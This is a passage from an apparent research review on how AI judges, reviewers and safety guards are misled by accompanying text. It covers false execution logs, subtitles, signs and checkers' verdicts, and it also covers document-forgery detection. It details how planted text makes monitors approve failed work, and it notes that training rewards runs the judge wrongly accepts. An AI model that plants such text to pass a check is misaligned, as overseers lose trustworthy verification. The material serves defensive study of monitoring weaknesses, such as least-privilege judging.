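| Reason for the false accept | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
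| Constraint violation | The task asks for the nearest car park, and the agent opens one without the judge checking its distance | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | The agent writes a note but never saves it | 5 | 27 |
| Surface match | The screen resembles the right one but isn't | 8 | 17 |

These are near misses, in which most of what the screen shows is consistent with success. In the case of the unsaved note, the editor showed the correct file name and the note's correct text. Xu's log-odds sketch predicts that a written claim of success should have the most influence in such cases. But the audit did not vary the text in these runs, so it can't show whether the judges relied on words or overlooked a detail.

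When GPT-5-mini judges wrongly rejected a run, the most common reason was that they relied too much on the final screenshot. In one run, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges missed the earlier evidence. Showing the simple GPT-5-mini judge only the final screenshot lowered its accuracy from 90.8% to 83.8%.

### Why a good average can hide a weakness

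Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 runs, and in 50 of them the agent has failed but the last screen and the agent's report both suggest success. The judge correctly assesses 94% of the 950 ordinary runs and 20% of the 50 misleading ones. It therefore gives 893 + 10 = 903 correct verdicts, an accuracy of 90.3%, which is about the same as the best mobile judge's. If 300 of the 1,000 runs were misleading and the judge's accuracy on each type stayed the same, its overall accuracy would fall to 71.8%.

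The share of misleading runs can grow without an attacker. In Wang and colleagues' data, the agent that used GPT-5-mini succeeded most often, but its failures were also harder to catch. The simple GPT-5-mini judge accepted 37.5% of them, compared with 10.7% of the other agents' failed runs.

The judge's leniency toward its own model could explain some of this gap, but judges that used other models had an average gap of about 16 points for the same agents. The comparison includes only 56 failures by the GPT-5-mini agent, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a judge's accuracy on weak agents' work may overstate its accuracy on stronger agents' work.

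Training can also increase the share of misleading runs, since runs that the judge wrongly accepts earn rewards. Wang and colleagues trained a small agent, UI-TARS-7B, with four sources of reward and then tested it with a program that checked the phone's actual state.

| Source of reward | Accuracy of the source | Share of its approvals that were right | Agent's best success rate on easy tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
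| Program that checks the phone's state | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

The agent did better with more accurate rewards. The program had an advantage because the final test used the same kind of check. The GPT-5.2 and Qwen judges were equally accurate, but the agent learned slightly more from GPT-5.2, whose approvals were more often right. This fits the idea that false accepts do more damage than false rejects in training, but the evidence is thin, because the agents trained with the two judges were tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks at the last checkpoint.

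### Reviewing another model's report

Some systems add a reviewer model that receives the same pictures along with an earlier model's report. The reviewer might correct the earlier model's mistake or repeat it. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured which happens in a study of misleading social media feeds. The attacker in the study can't alter the model or its instructions, but can publish authentic pictures with accurate captions, selected and ordered so that together they suggest something false about an event.

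One study tested 12 VLMs on 544 false claims about events in 61 videos. Each model judged whether a claim was true. A reviewer model then received the video feed and the first model's reports, which contained its verdicts, confidence and reasons. The reviewers still accepted between 35.3% and 76.7% of the false claims, depending on the pair of models.

Some pairs did much better than others. When GPT-5.4 reviewed GPT-6 Sol's work, the share of accepted claims fell from 61.9% to 39.7%, but when Qwen3-VL-8B reviewed Qwen3-VL-32B's work, it fell only from 78.9% to 76.7%. Because the reviewer was often a different model from the one that did the work, these figures don't show whether reading the report helped. GPT-5.4 might have rejected just as many claims from the feed alone.

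A smaller experiment separated the two by using Qwen3-VL-8B as both the first model and the reviewer and changing only what the reviewer received. The first model accepted 53 of 72 false claims and rejected the other 19. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| What the reviewer received | Errors corrected, of 53 | New errors, of 19 | False claims accepted, of 72 |
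|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feed only | 8 | 8 | 53 |
| Feed and the first model's verdicts | 7 | 4 | 50 |
| Feed and full reports | 6 | 2 | 49 |

When the reviewer saw more of the first model's report, it made fewer new errors but also corrected slightly fewer of the first model's errors. It moved closer to the first model's verdict whether that verdict was right or wrong. The number of corrections differed by only one or two cases, so the firmer result is that the reviewer repeated most of the errors under every condition. A majority vote over repeated answers from the first model did no better and raised the number of accepted claims to 57.

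These errors came mostly from the pictures, so they are not examples of text dominance. On one group of videos, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 72.1% of false claims when given the pictures alone and 63.7% when given the feed with its captions. The experiment is evidence about what a second model's opinion adds when both models work from the same misleading pictures.

The form of the report affected the reviewer's confidence more than its verdicts. The reviewer gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 22 of its 50 false accepts when it saw only the first model's verdicts, and in all 49 when it saw full reports. A rule that sent approvals with confidence below 0.8 to a person would have caught 28 of the false accepts in the first case and none in the second.

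## Experiments with models that judge video

A screenshot shows a screen at one moment, but a model that judges video often has to decide whether an event happened. Some systems also give the model text describing what was supposed to happen. Two studies from autumn 2026 kept the frames fixed and changed only this text.

### Clips in which the event never happens

*Don't Read the Log*, by Xu (September 2026), concerns systems in which a language model plans shots, calls a video generator and asks a judge whether each clip meets the user's request. Rejected clips go back for repair. Some of these systems show the judge the execution log, because a long job can fail in the plan or in a tool call as well as in the picture.

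To make test cases, Xu wrote prompts with two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. The generator made some clips from the full prompt and others from a version that replaced the second event with something neutral, such as looking out of the window. About a third of the clips made from the altered prompts showed the second event anyway, even when the prompt stated that the woman never drinks. A logged prompt is therefore an unreliable record of whether the second event happens in the clip, whether or not the prompt includes it. Xu labelled every clip by eye and dropped the unclear ones, which left 50 clips that show the second event and 59 that don't.

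Each judge received 16 frames and had to decide whether the second event happened. The added text was a narration transcript, a subtitle in the frames or an execution log. It contained either a claim that the event happened or the name of the neutral action instead. The table gives results for the execution log.

| Judge | Failures accepted, no text | Failures accepted, log claims success | Successes accepted, no text | Successes accepted, log contradicts |
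|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 96% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 96% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12% | 14% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 88% | 88% |

The log in this test reported that the generator had returned a file, that a consistency check had passed, and that another check had found all the events present. The judges may therefore have been trusting the log's claim that the clip had been inspected. A later experiment on 36 of the failures better measures the effect of a success message alone. When the log contained only the plan and the generator's "success" status, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 72% of these failures and Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 25%.

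The larger Qwen model was harder to mislead with other text. Its false accepts rose to 17% with narration that claimed the event and to 10% with a subtitle, compared with 47% and 54% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Xu conjectures that training on records of tool use teaches models to treat a tool's output as authoritative. Telling the open judges that logs and narration were not evidence and should be ignored lowered false accepts only to between 41% and 63% when the judges saw the log.

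The log hardly changed the closed judges' verdicts, but not all of these judges were tested on every clip. GPT-5.4 mini judged all 109 clips, GPT-5.5 judged 67 and Claude Opus 5 judged 26. Only ten of Opus 5's clips were failures, too few to rule out a fairly large effect. It accepted one of the ten both with and without the log. DeepSeek-V4, which read another model's description of the frames, accepted 9% of failures with the log and 6% without it.

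Other text did change closed judges' verdicts. A subtitle claiming that the event had happened raised GPT-5.4 mini's false accepts from about 7 to 16 of the 59 failures (12% to 27%). In a separate test, judges decided whether two shots showed the same person in the same clothes. Claude Opus 5 accepted all 17 matching pairs without a log entry, but rejected about four of them with a log entry stating that a new character had replaced the first one. GPT-5.4 mini accepted every matching pair with or without the entry.

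### Near misses and clear videos

Xu also tested the three Qwen judges on real videos of ten kinds of action from the standard UCF101 collection, and this time the logs caused mostly wrong rejections rather than wrong acceptances. A log naming the requested action raised acceptance of videos that showed a different action by 20 percentage points for the smallest judge and by 5 to 7 points for the others. When the video did show the requested action, a log naming a different one cut acceptance from 80–89% to 10–21%.

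False accepts are rarer here, as Xu's log-odds sketch predicts, because the frames show a different action. In a video of a person applying eye make-up, every frame is evidence against the claim that they are applying lipstick. The woman holding the mug, by contrast, might have taken a sip between two sampled frames.

The sketch doesn't explain the false rejects as easily. A log naming lipstick beside frames of eye make-up conflicts with the picture just as much as a log naming eye make-up beside frames of lipstick. If the text shifted the judgement equally in each direction, clear frames should have outweighed it in both cases. Instead, the judges usually answered no in both. Perhaps they approve a clip only when neither the picture nor the text counts against it, which would also explain why they approve a near miss with a supporting log. The judging prompt described the model as a "strict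 video verifier", which may encourage this, but Xu did not compare it with a milder prompt.

### A ceiling on what repair can achieve

To measure how false accepts limit repair, Xu simulated a repair loop that started from the 36 failed clips. In each round, the judge received the clip and its log. If it rejected the clip, the system could generate a new clip, add narration or ask the judge to check the current one.

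Qwen3-VL-8B approved 26 of the 36 failures before any repair took place. Those 26 never returned to the loop, so even a perfect repair method could fix only the other ten. If α is the share of failures that the judge accepts at the start, then

share of these jobs that end well ≤ 1 − α.

With α = 0.72, the limit is 0.28. Xu tested four ways of choosing repairs, and three reached exactly this limit while the judge passed every clip. One of the three had a language model choose, and it chose to generate a new clip all 13 times. It never used words alone to get a clip approved, but the judge still passed 26 bad clips. The fourth method tried the cheapest repairs first and ended with only 22% of the clips correct.

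The limit may not be reached, because the judge may approve a new clip that also fails. In the simulation, a new clip showed the event 85% of the time, so these losses were small.

The limit applies to jobs whose first attempt fails, so an operator's overall figures would look better. If a share *f* of first attempts fail and no good clip gets worse, the final share of good clips is at most 1 − *f*α. With *f* = 0.3 and α = 0.72, at most 78% of the final clips would be good, and the other 22% would be bad clips that the judge had approved.

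### One judge's verdict as another's evidence

Developers often run an inexpensive checker during the work and a stronger judge at the end, and the judge's log may include the checker's result. Xu modelled this by writing Qwen3-VL-8B's verdict on each failed clip into the log as a pass or fail, then giving that log to Qwen3-VL-32B. The larger model approved 9 of the 36 failures with the plain log and 25 with the smaller model's verdict added.

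Xu describes the combined error rate with the formula

α_final = α + *p*(1 − α)α_check.

Here α is the stronger judge's own false-accept rate, α_check is the checker's, and *p* is the probability that a "pass" from the checker leads the stronger judge to accept a failure it would otherwise have caught. With α = 0.08, α_check = 0.72 and α_final = 0.69, *p* is 0.92, so the stronger judge seems to have followed the checker's verdict in 92% of such cases.

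That estimate is somewhat too high because it uses the stronger judge's 8% error rate from the frames alone, which the plain log had already raised to 25%. With α = 0.25, *p* is about 0.82. The formula also assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes, but both are Qwen models given the same frames.

The checker was this lenient because it had also been given the log. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 14% of the failures when it was given only the frames. With α_check = 0.14, α = 0.25 and *p* = 0.82, the formula gives a final rate of about 34% instead of 69%. Withholding the log from the checker would prevent much of the damage, even if the final judge relied on the checker as much as before.

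### Showing the judge only the relevant evidence

Xu's remedy, least-privilege judging, applies the computer security principle that each component should have access only to what it needs. Whoever writes a requirement also states which kind of evidence can settle it. The software then sends the judge only the frames if the requirement is visual, or only the log if it is about the process. The table gives results from the repair loop when the system responded to every rejection by generating a new clip, which uses one unit.

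| Judge | What it saw | Failures accepted at the start | Clips correct at the end | Average cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames and log | 72% | 28% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames only | 14% | 86% | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames and log | 25% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames, log and the 8B verdict | 69% | 31% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames only | 8% | 92% | 1.53 |

The cost with the smaller judge triples because the system now regenerates the failures that judge used to approve. The cost with the larger judge is even higher, probably in part because it also rejects more good clips. In the first test, it accepted only 82% of the successes when judging from the frames alone.

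To counter subtitles, the software also runs OCR on every frame it samples for a visual requirement and blurs any text it finds. A subtitle claiming that the event happened raised Qwen3-VL-8B's false accepts from 14% to 50%, and blurring brought them back to 14%. Blurring also cut the false rejects caused by a contradicting subtitle from 18% to 3%. Xu tried having the judge describe the frames before deciding, but the description repeated the caption's claims. This method lowered false accepts only to 28%, and it reduced the share of successes the judge recognised from 97% to 77%.

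Sending only the log for process requirements reduced accuracy slightly. Qwen3-VL-8B made no errors on three of the four requirements tested, with or without the frames. On the fourth, whether the agent had written a plan before generating, its accuracy was 89% with the log alone and 93% with both the log and the frames.

The method guarantees that a log can't influence a visual verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong because the judge may misread the video. Masking also doesn't suit some requirements. If a user asks for a shop sign that reads "Open", masking would hide the evidence. Xu notes that masking handles captions but not text that belongs to the scene, such as a generated whiteboard with the plan written on it. The loop was a simulation, all the open judges were Qwen models, and the labels came from contact sheets of six frames per clip, which could miss a brief event.

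### One log line beside robot footage

Robot video is hard to judge even without misleading text. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that the best of 13 VLM-based judges on FailBench reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would give 0.5.

Zhao and Yang (October 2026), whose study includes the example of the pen that never reached the robot's right arm, applied Xu's idea to robot footage. They drew 240 short intervals from a collection of labelled robot recordings. The robot was making progress on its task in half of the intervals ("Rising") and losing progress in the other half ("Falling"). They then added one log line with the claim that the robot was either making or losing progress. For comparison, they used a neutral line of similar length about how the camera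 had recorded the frames.

A judge can answer correctly without following the motion. Of the 120 Rising intervals, 97 came from the start of a recording, compared with three of the 120 Falling ones, so a judge could score well by recognising a robot that had just begun. To control for this, the researchers also showed the frames in reverse. An arm carrying an object away from a plate appears to bring it closer when the frames run backwards, so a judge that follows the motion should change its answer. The researchers counted a Falling interval only if the judge answered Falling in the normal order and Rising in reverse. A scripted judge that guessed from clip length and copied the log never passed this filter.

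The table shows how many of these correct Falling verdicts changed to Rising.

| Judge | Verdicts tested | Changed with the progress line | Changed with the neutral line | Changed on a repeat without text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 5 |

The last two columns matter because some verdicts change for no relevant reason. After subtracting the changes under the neutral line, the progress line changed 9.5% of Gemini's verdicts, 18.9% of Qwen's and 35.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Each judge had a different set of eligible intervals, but on the 56 that all three shared, the effects were 1.8, 16.1 and 21.4 percentage points, so Gemini's effect nearly disappeared.

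A line stating that the robot was losing ground had a larger effect, reducing correct Rising verdicts by 12.5 points for Gemini, 38.0 for Qwen and 56.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. As in Xu's real videos, text turned favourable verdicts unfavourable more easily than the reverse.

Another test used claims that the whole task was complete. For each task, GPT-6 Luna wrote eight such claims and eight unrelated lines about the logging software. An interval counted as a success if at least one claim changed the model's verdict from Falling to Rising and the one selected for a second call did so again. For Qwen, this happened in 37 of 73 intervals, compared with seven for the unrelated lines. Having eight attempts doesn't explain the difference, which was still 35.8 points when averaged over all eight claims. The frames visibly contradicted the claim in 29 of the 37 cases and didn't show whether it was true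 in the other eight. The claims had no detectable effect on Gemini, although the simpler progress line had changed some of its verdicts.

Adding the sentence "The following execution log may be inaccurate; judge from the frames" before the log removed most of the progress line's effect. With this warning, GPT-6.1 Sol changed one of its 91 correct verdicts, compared with 32 without it. When the log was false, the warning raised accuracy on Falling intervals from 73% to 91% for Gemini and from 58% to 81% for Qwen.

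The warning also made the judges less responsive to true logs. Under the original prompt, a true log raised Gemini's accuracy on Falling intervals by 11.7 points over the neutral line, but this gain disappeared with the warning. Qwen's gain fell from 18.6 to 12.5 points. That isn't necessarily a loss, because these logs gave the answer and no other information about the scene.

A longer instruction, to describe the visible change first and use the log only where it agreed with the frames, helped Gemini. But Qwen's accuracy on Falling intervals with a false log barely changed, from 58% to 56%, and with the neutral line it fell from 78% to 61%.

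### Comparing the two log studies

One study suggests that leading closed models ignore logs, while in the other, a newer closed model changed a third of its correct verdicts. The two studies differ in design in several ways.

| | Study of generated clips | Study of robot footage |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models from OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Pictures | 16 frames, 336 pixels on the short side | Up to 12 frames at low image detail |
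| Question | Did the requested event happen? | Is the task moving toward its goal or away from it? |
| False text | Several lines about tool calls and checks | One sentence that restates a possible answer |
| Instruction against the text | Ignore narration, subtitles, logs and plans | The log may be inaccurate, so judge from the frames |
| Position of that instruction | In the system prompt | Directly before the log |

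Low image detail is a plausible cause, since models in the cue-combination experiments relied more on text as the picture got blurrier. But GPT-6.1 Sol judged 85% of Falling and 95% of Rising intervals correctly from the low-detail frames, so the frames usually showed enough for it to answer. Its confidence in those answers may still have been slight.

Zhao and Yang also limited the models' reasoning, running GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort, Gemini at minimal effort and Qwen with reasoning off. A model that reasons for longer might compare the log with the frames more carefully. It might also use the extra reasoning to justify the log's account, as the judges with agreement bias did when they reviewed screenshots.

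The wording could matter just as much. The progress line states that the object "is moving toward its goal state", which nearly repeats the question's definition of Rising, so the judge can answer by matching the two sentences. Xu's logs are formatted like software output, and a judge could discount them if it has learned that a "success" status is weak evidence.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Running GPT-6.1 Sol on the mug clips at two levels of image detail and two levels of reasoning would separate the effects of several of them. Without such a test, Xu's results for closed models do not show that a newer model, or the same model with less image detail or reasoning, will ignore a log.

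The one-line warning worked on recent models, but Xu's older open models still had false-accept rates of at least 41% when told to ignore text. Newer models may follow such instructions better, or a warning may work best immediately before the text it concerns. Xu's log also contained a supposed check of the clip, which is harder to dismiss than a bare statement. Deng and colleagues warned older models that accompanying text might contain errors, but many still followed false descriptions. An operator therefore can't assume that a warning tested on GPT-6.1 Sol will protect a small open judge. Both papers recommend withholding the log when the requirement is visual.

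### Signs in view of a safety guard

The operator of a live safety guard can withhold a log from it, but not a sign in the camera's view. *EgoSafetyBench* (June 2026) tested ten open and closed VLMs as guards for robots in homes and factories. Its 1,200 scenarios show the robot's view, with annotations for every half-second. In 400 of them, the scene includes a sign, sticker or label that may misrepresent the physical situation, and each misleading one has a truthful counterpart.

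All ten guard models performed worse when scenes contained misleading signs. Some missed up to a third of the hazards, while others still detected hazards but also raised alarms at safe scenes.

*EgoSafetyBench* reports that apparent robustness often came from indiscriminate alarms and not from physical reasoning. A guard that raises an alarm whenever a sign is visible would catch every hazard beside a sign falsely marked "safe", so it would look completely resistant to the deception. The matched versions reveal the problem because the guard would also raise an alarm at a harmless scene with a truthful sign.

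False alarms accumulate quickly in a live feed. A guard that decides every half-second makes 7,200 decisions an hour. If it flagged 1% of them in a safe room, it would produce 72 alarms an hour, unless the software merged repeated ones.

Zhao and Yang describe the sign videos as generated, so the exact rates may not hold for footage from real cameras. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary recorded video but pasted the text over the frames. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote text that contradicted each video, and this text stayed on screen throughout. Models then answered questions with four options, one of which matched the false text. The table gives their accuracy on videos from three existing collections.

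| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6% | 34.7% | 15.7% |

Qwen3-VL-30B scored 15.7% on TemporalBench, below the 25% expected from guessing. Difficulty understanding the videos can't fully explain a score that low, so the false text must have drawn the model toward a particular wrong option. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on all three collections, but the questions concern everyday activities rather than hazards, and none required raising an alarm in time.

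### Security-camera footage

Studies of real surveillance video measure how well models recognise crimes when there is no misleading text. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model described a clip, and a separate text classifier matched the description to a label.

On RWF-2000, which has only two labels, fighting and normal activity, the models scored 82% to 86% and raised false alarms on 8.5% to 24.5% of normal clips. On UCF-Crime, which has 13 kinds of incident plus normal activity, they scored only 27% to 35% with a prompt that listed the categories. Even that scoring was lenient, because a long video counted as correct if the model found the right label in any part of it.

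Examples in the prompt could make a model more likely to report crime. Adding four labelled pictures raised Gemma 3 4B's false-alarm rate on normal UCF-Crime footage from 22% to 69% and slightly lowered its accuracy. All four pictures showed incidents, which may have biased the model toward reporting them. VideoLLaMA3-7B's false-alarm rate, however, fell from 20% to 5%. Blurring faces for privacy lowered accuracy on RWF-2000 by 2 to 5 points and raised false alarms for all four models.

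Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (*VESSI*, 2026) asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether single frames from UCF-Crime showed a named crime. A person marked whether the crime was recognisable in each of 5,909 frames from 65 videos.

| Model | Crime frames flagged | Other frames flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.4% | 6.4% | 18.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.7% | 17.8% | 22.9 |
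| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 78.3% | 55.0% | 23.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 94.7% | 82.0% | 12.8 |

The models differed far more in how readily they answered yes than in how well they separated crime frames from other frames. InstructBLIP caught nearly every crime because it flagged nearly every frame. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 67% of the full set of crime videos, which could help an investigator decide what to watch first, but it missed three quarters of the crime frames.

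The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Cavasin and colleagues asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, LLaVA replied "uncertain" for 80% of frames. The software counted those replies as no alarm.

Neither surveillance study added false text, and researchers do not appear to have published a test that does so on real security footage. It is therefore unknown how often a false incident report, a wrong camera caption or a sign in view would make a current model miss a crime or report one that never happened. The models in these two studies are small and mostly old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the leading models of late 2026. A direct test would need to pair the same footage with true, false and neutral text. Without the neutral version, a model such as InstructBLIP would seem to resist a false "all clear" only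 because it flags almost every frame.

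## Tests on forged and altered documents

A model can ignore a misleading note in a photograph, but it can't ignore the text on a bank statement, because the words and figures are the content. If someone has altered the total, a model that transcribes it correctly still reports a false figure.

Someone checking a document has to read what it states, check whether its statements agree with each other and with the applicant's other papers, and determine whether anyone altered the pixels or the file. A model that reads well can do the first and help with the second. Detecting alterations depends on traces unrelated to what the text says, such as a slight change in noise or compression around one digit.

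### Small edits

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could find a single changed number. They used two AI image editors to change one numeric field in each of 4,061 real receipts and forms. The changed field covered a median of 0.92% of the image. The test set contained 812 altered images and 812 genuine ones.

The study compared GPT-4o with two specialist detectors. TruFor looks for breaks in the noise pattern that a camera leaves across a photograph. DTD, called DocTamper in the paper after its training data, looks for irregular lettering and compression. The researchers measured the AUC of all three, which is the chance of giving a random altered image a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. TruFor reached 0.751, DTD 0.563 and GPT-4o 0.509, where guessing would give 0.5.

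For the specialists, they also measured how well the suspected region matched the real one:

IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them.

TruFor scored 0.358 and DTD 0.020. DTD's creators had reported an IoU of 0.71 on their own test images, but those contained conventional edits such as copying and pasting. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) explains that AI editing can remove the sharp boundaries that such detectors rely on.

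Forgeries made with later editing tools remain hard to detect. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, researchers made more than 3,000 further forgeries with GPT-Image-2, on which TruFor scored 0.599 and DTD scored 0.585. GPT-Image-2 itself classified nearly 85% of the fakes as genuine.

General models also do badly on a wider range of forgeries. For *TextShield-R1*, Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 45,971 fake and 45,514 real images of documents, identity-style cards and text in everyday scenes. Models had to decide whether each image was real, partly altered or wholly generated, and to identify and locate any altered text. The researchers also trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for this task, called TextShield-R1.

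| Model | Correct verdicts | Altered text identified | IoU | Correct verdicts, new image sources |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.6% | 6.4% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the benchmark | 79.1% | 24.3% | 18.2% | 71.1% |
| TextShield-R1 | 88.1% | 47.6% | 57.8% | 72.9% |

About half the benchmark's images are real, so a model that always answered "real" would probably do about as well as GPT-4o. TextShield-R1's lead over ordinary training shrinks from 9.0 points to 1.8 on images from new sources, although it still locates the altered text much better. The smaller lead matters to lenders, who regularly receive layouts that no detector was trained on. In an identity-document challenge described by Korshunov (2025), a private set of unfamiliar documents counted for 70% of the final score.

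Training a model to detect alterations can also make it worse at reading text. When Qu and colleagues first trained their model only to classify photographs as real, altered or generated, its score for classifying text images rose from 75.8% to 80.9%, but the share of altered text it identified fell from 21.9% to 12.7%. For the final model, they added training on locating altered objects and reading genuine text, which raised both figures.

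### A correct verdict without the location

GenText-Forensics, a competition at the ACM Multimedia conference in November 2026, required entrants to give a verdict, the location of each alteration and a written explanation. *Evidence-Guided Detection, Localization and Explanation for Text-Centric Image Forensics* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second. The table gives its results on the team's own validation images.

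| System | Balanced accuracy of verdicts | IoU |
|---|---:|---:|
| TruFor | 94.6% | 54.3% |
| DTD | 95.1% | 61.6% |
| DINOv3-Conv, a visual classifier | 99.6% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 96.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.2% | 26.8% |
| Second-place system | 99.6% | 69.9% |

These versions of the VLMs had probably learned from the competition's data, because their verdicts are much better than those untrained models give on the TextShield-R1 benchmark. They match the specialists on verdicts but locate the alterations far less precisely. DINOv3-Conv, a purely visual system, has the same weakness. A detector can learn some general property of the forged images in a dataset without finding the edit, and a reviewer who receives its verdict still doesn't know which figure to question.

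DTD did much better here than on AIForge-Doc, partly because Liu and colleagues had trained it on the competition's forgeries. An operator who downloads a specialist detector and uses it unchanged will probably get worse results. *DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 published detectors on eight datasets without further training. The datasets, which all predate AI editing, include receipts and identity cards. The detectors often gave altered pixels higher scores than genuine ones, but the standard cut-off of 0.5 failed to separate them. Choosing a new cut-off from ten sample images recovered 39% to 55% of the performance lost by using the standard one in representative cases.

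### Why general models miss fine traces

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Sharp Eyes to Expert Mind*, give two reasons why VLMs can miss altered characters. An altered character occupies very few of a VLM's image patches, and the model's earlier training rewarded understanding meaning rather than noticing faint irregularities.

The median altered field in AIForge-Doc covers 5,589 pixels, about the area of seven patches of 28 by 28 pixels. The largest scans in the dataset have 35 million pixels, and reducing one of them to two million pixels would shrink each digit to about a quarter of its original width. But resolution alone probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's score, because TruFor did better with images reduced to fit within 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

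Lin and colleagues found that connecting a specialist to a VLM worked no better than using the specialist alone. They got better results by training the VLM's early layers to imitate the specialist's internal representations. The competition systems did benefit from combining the two kinds of model, though the VLM helped only modestly to find alterations. In the second-place system, an improved DTD identified the suspected regions and the VLM wrote the report.

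*Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (Koltsov, Vatolin and colleagues, 2026) describes the third-place system, which used a VLM to discard DTD's false alarms. This raised the average IoU from 0.640 to 0.667, whereas filtering with purely visual classifiers lowered it to 0.611. The VLM had difficulty finding the regions from coordinates alone. The system's overall score was 0.659 when the researchers listed the coordinates beside a clean image and 0.794 when they drew numbered boxes on the page.

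### Contradictions that leave no visual trace

Visual detectors have the opposite weakness. Koltsov and colleagues note that if a forger replaces one cleanly printed word with another, a detector of visual traces may find nothing, and only the surrounding text can reveal the change.

*DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forged baseball card. Visual inspection catches irregular lettering in the player's name but misses the altered statistics. The card gives a batting average of .381, although 135 hits in 480 attempts make .281. It also states that the player was born in 1987 and turned professional in 1992, at the age of five. The DocShield system looks for visual and logical faults separately, then compares them. On one benchmark it beat GPT-4o by 23.4 points on a combined measure of detection, localization and explanation, but that benchmark contains images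 of signs and shop fronts rather than documents.

Logical checks work especially well on wholly generated receipts. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 300 real receipts with 935 made by OpenAI's image generator. The generator drew plausible numbers without calculating them, so subtotals often didn't match the items. The researchers asked five models to check each receipt's appearance, arithmetic and facts such as addresses, then decide whether it was generated.

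Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an F1 score of 0.975. F1 combines the share of flagged receipts that are fake with the share of fakes caught. Because three quarters of the receipts were fake, a detector that flagged every receipt would score 0.86. Grok 4 came close to doing so, catching nearly all the fakes but flagging 90.3% of the real receipts. Llama 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged only 2.3% of real receipts.

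This success is compatible with GPT-4o's failure on AIForge-Doc, because a generated receipt has many figures to check against each other, and a changed telephone number may not conflict with anything else on the page. In AIForge-Doc, 931 of the altered fields were telephone numbers, and only about a quarter of the images came from the collection with mostly price changes. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether any value "had been digitally altered", without telling it to add up the items. A consistency check should catch a changed total that no longer matches the items, although Wu and colleagues conclude that such checks are ineffective for every type of field.

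An unlikely statement in a document is weaker evidence of forgery than an impossible one. *SEED* (2026) reproduces a sample competition report that lists a 5:00 a.m. meeting as a sign of fraud because it "contradicts standard business practice". The report also cites misaligned lettering, but the unusual time alone would not justify rejecting the document. A model that relies on its language prior in this way could reject genuine documents from people with unusual jobs or incomes.

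### Experienced loan reviewers

Professional document reviewers also miss most alterations. In October 2026, Ren, Shen and colleagues gave three experienced reviewers packages of forged bank statements, payslips and tax forms (*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, 2026). The researchers had replaced the name, address and identifiers in 47 genuine PDFs with those of fictitious applicants, leaving the amounts and dates unchanged. The reviewers knew they were taking part in research but not that the files were forged.

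Only 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6%) cited something the editing had changed. All 14 concerned mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement.

| Inconsistency in the file | Judgements | Cited a real change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only with other documents in the package | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

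The statements' appearance didn't help the reviewers. In seven cases they correctly noticed conflicting account numbers and also complained of odd backgrounds or cropped transactions, but the genuine statements had the same backgrounds and cropping. They suspected three other files only because of features that were also in the originals, such as a large transfer.

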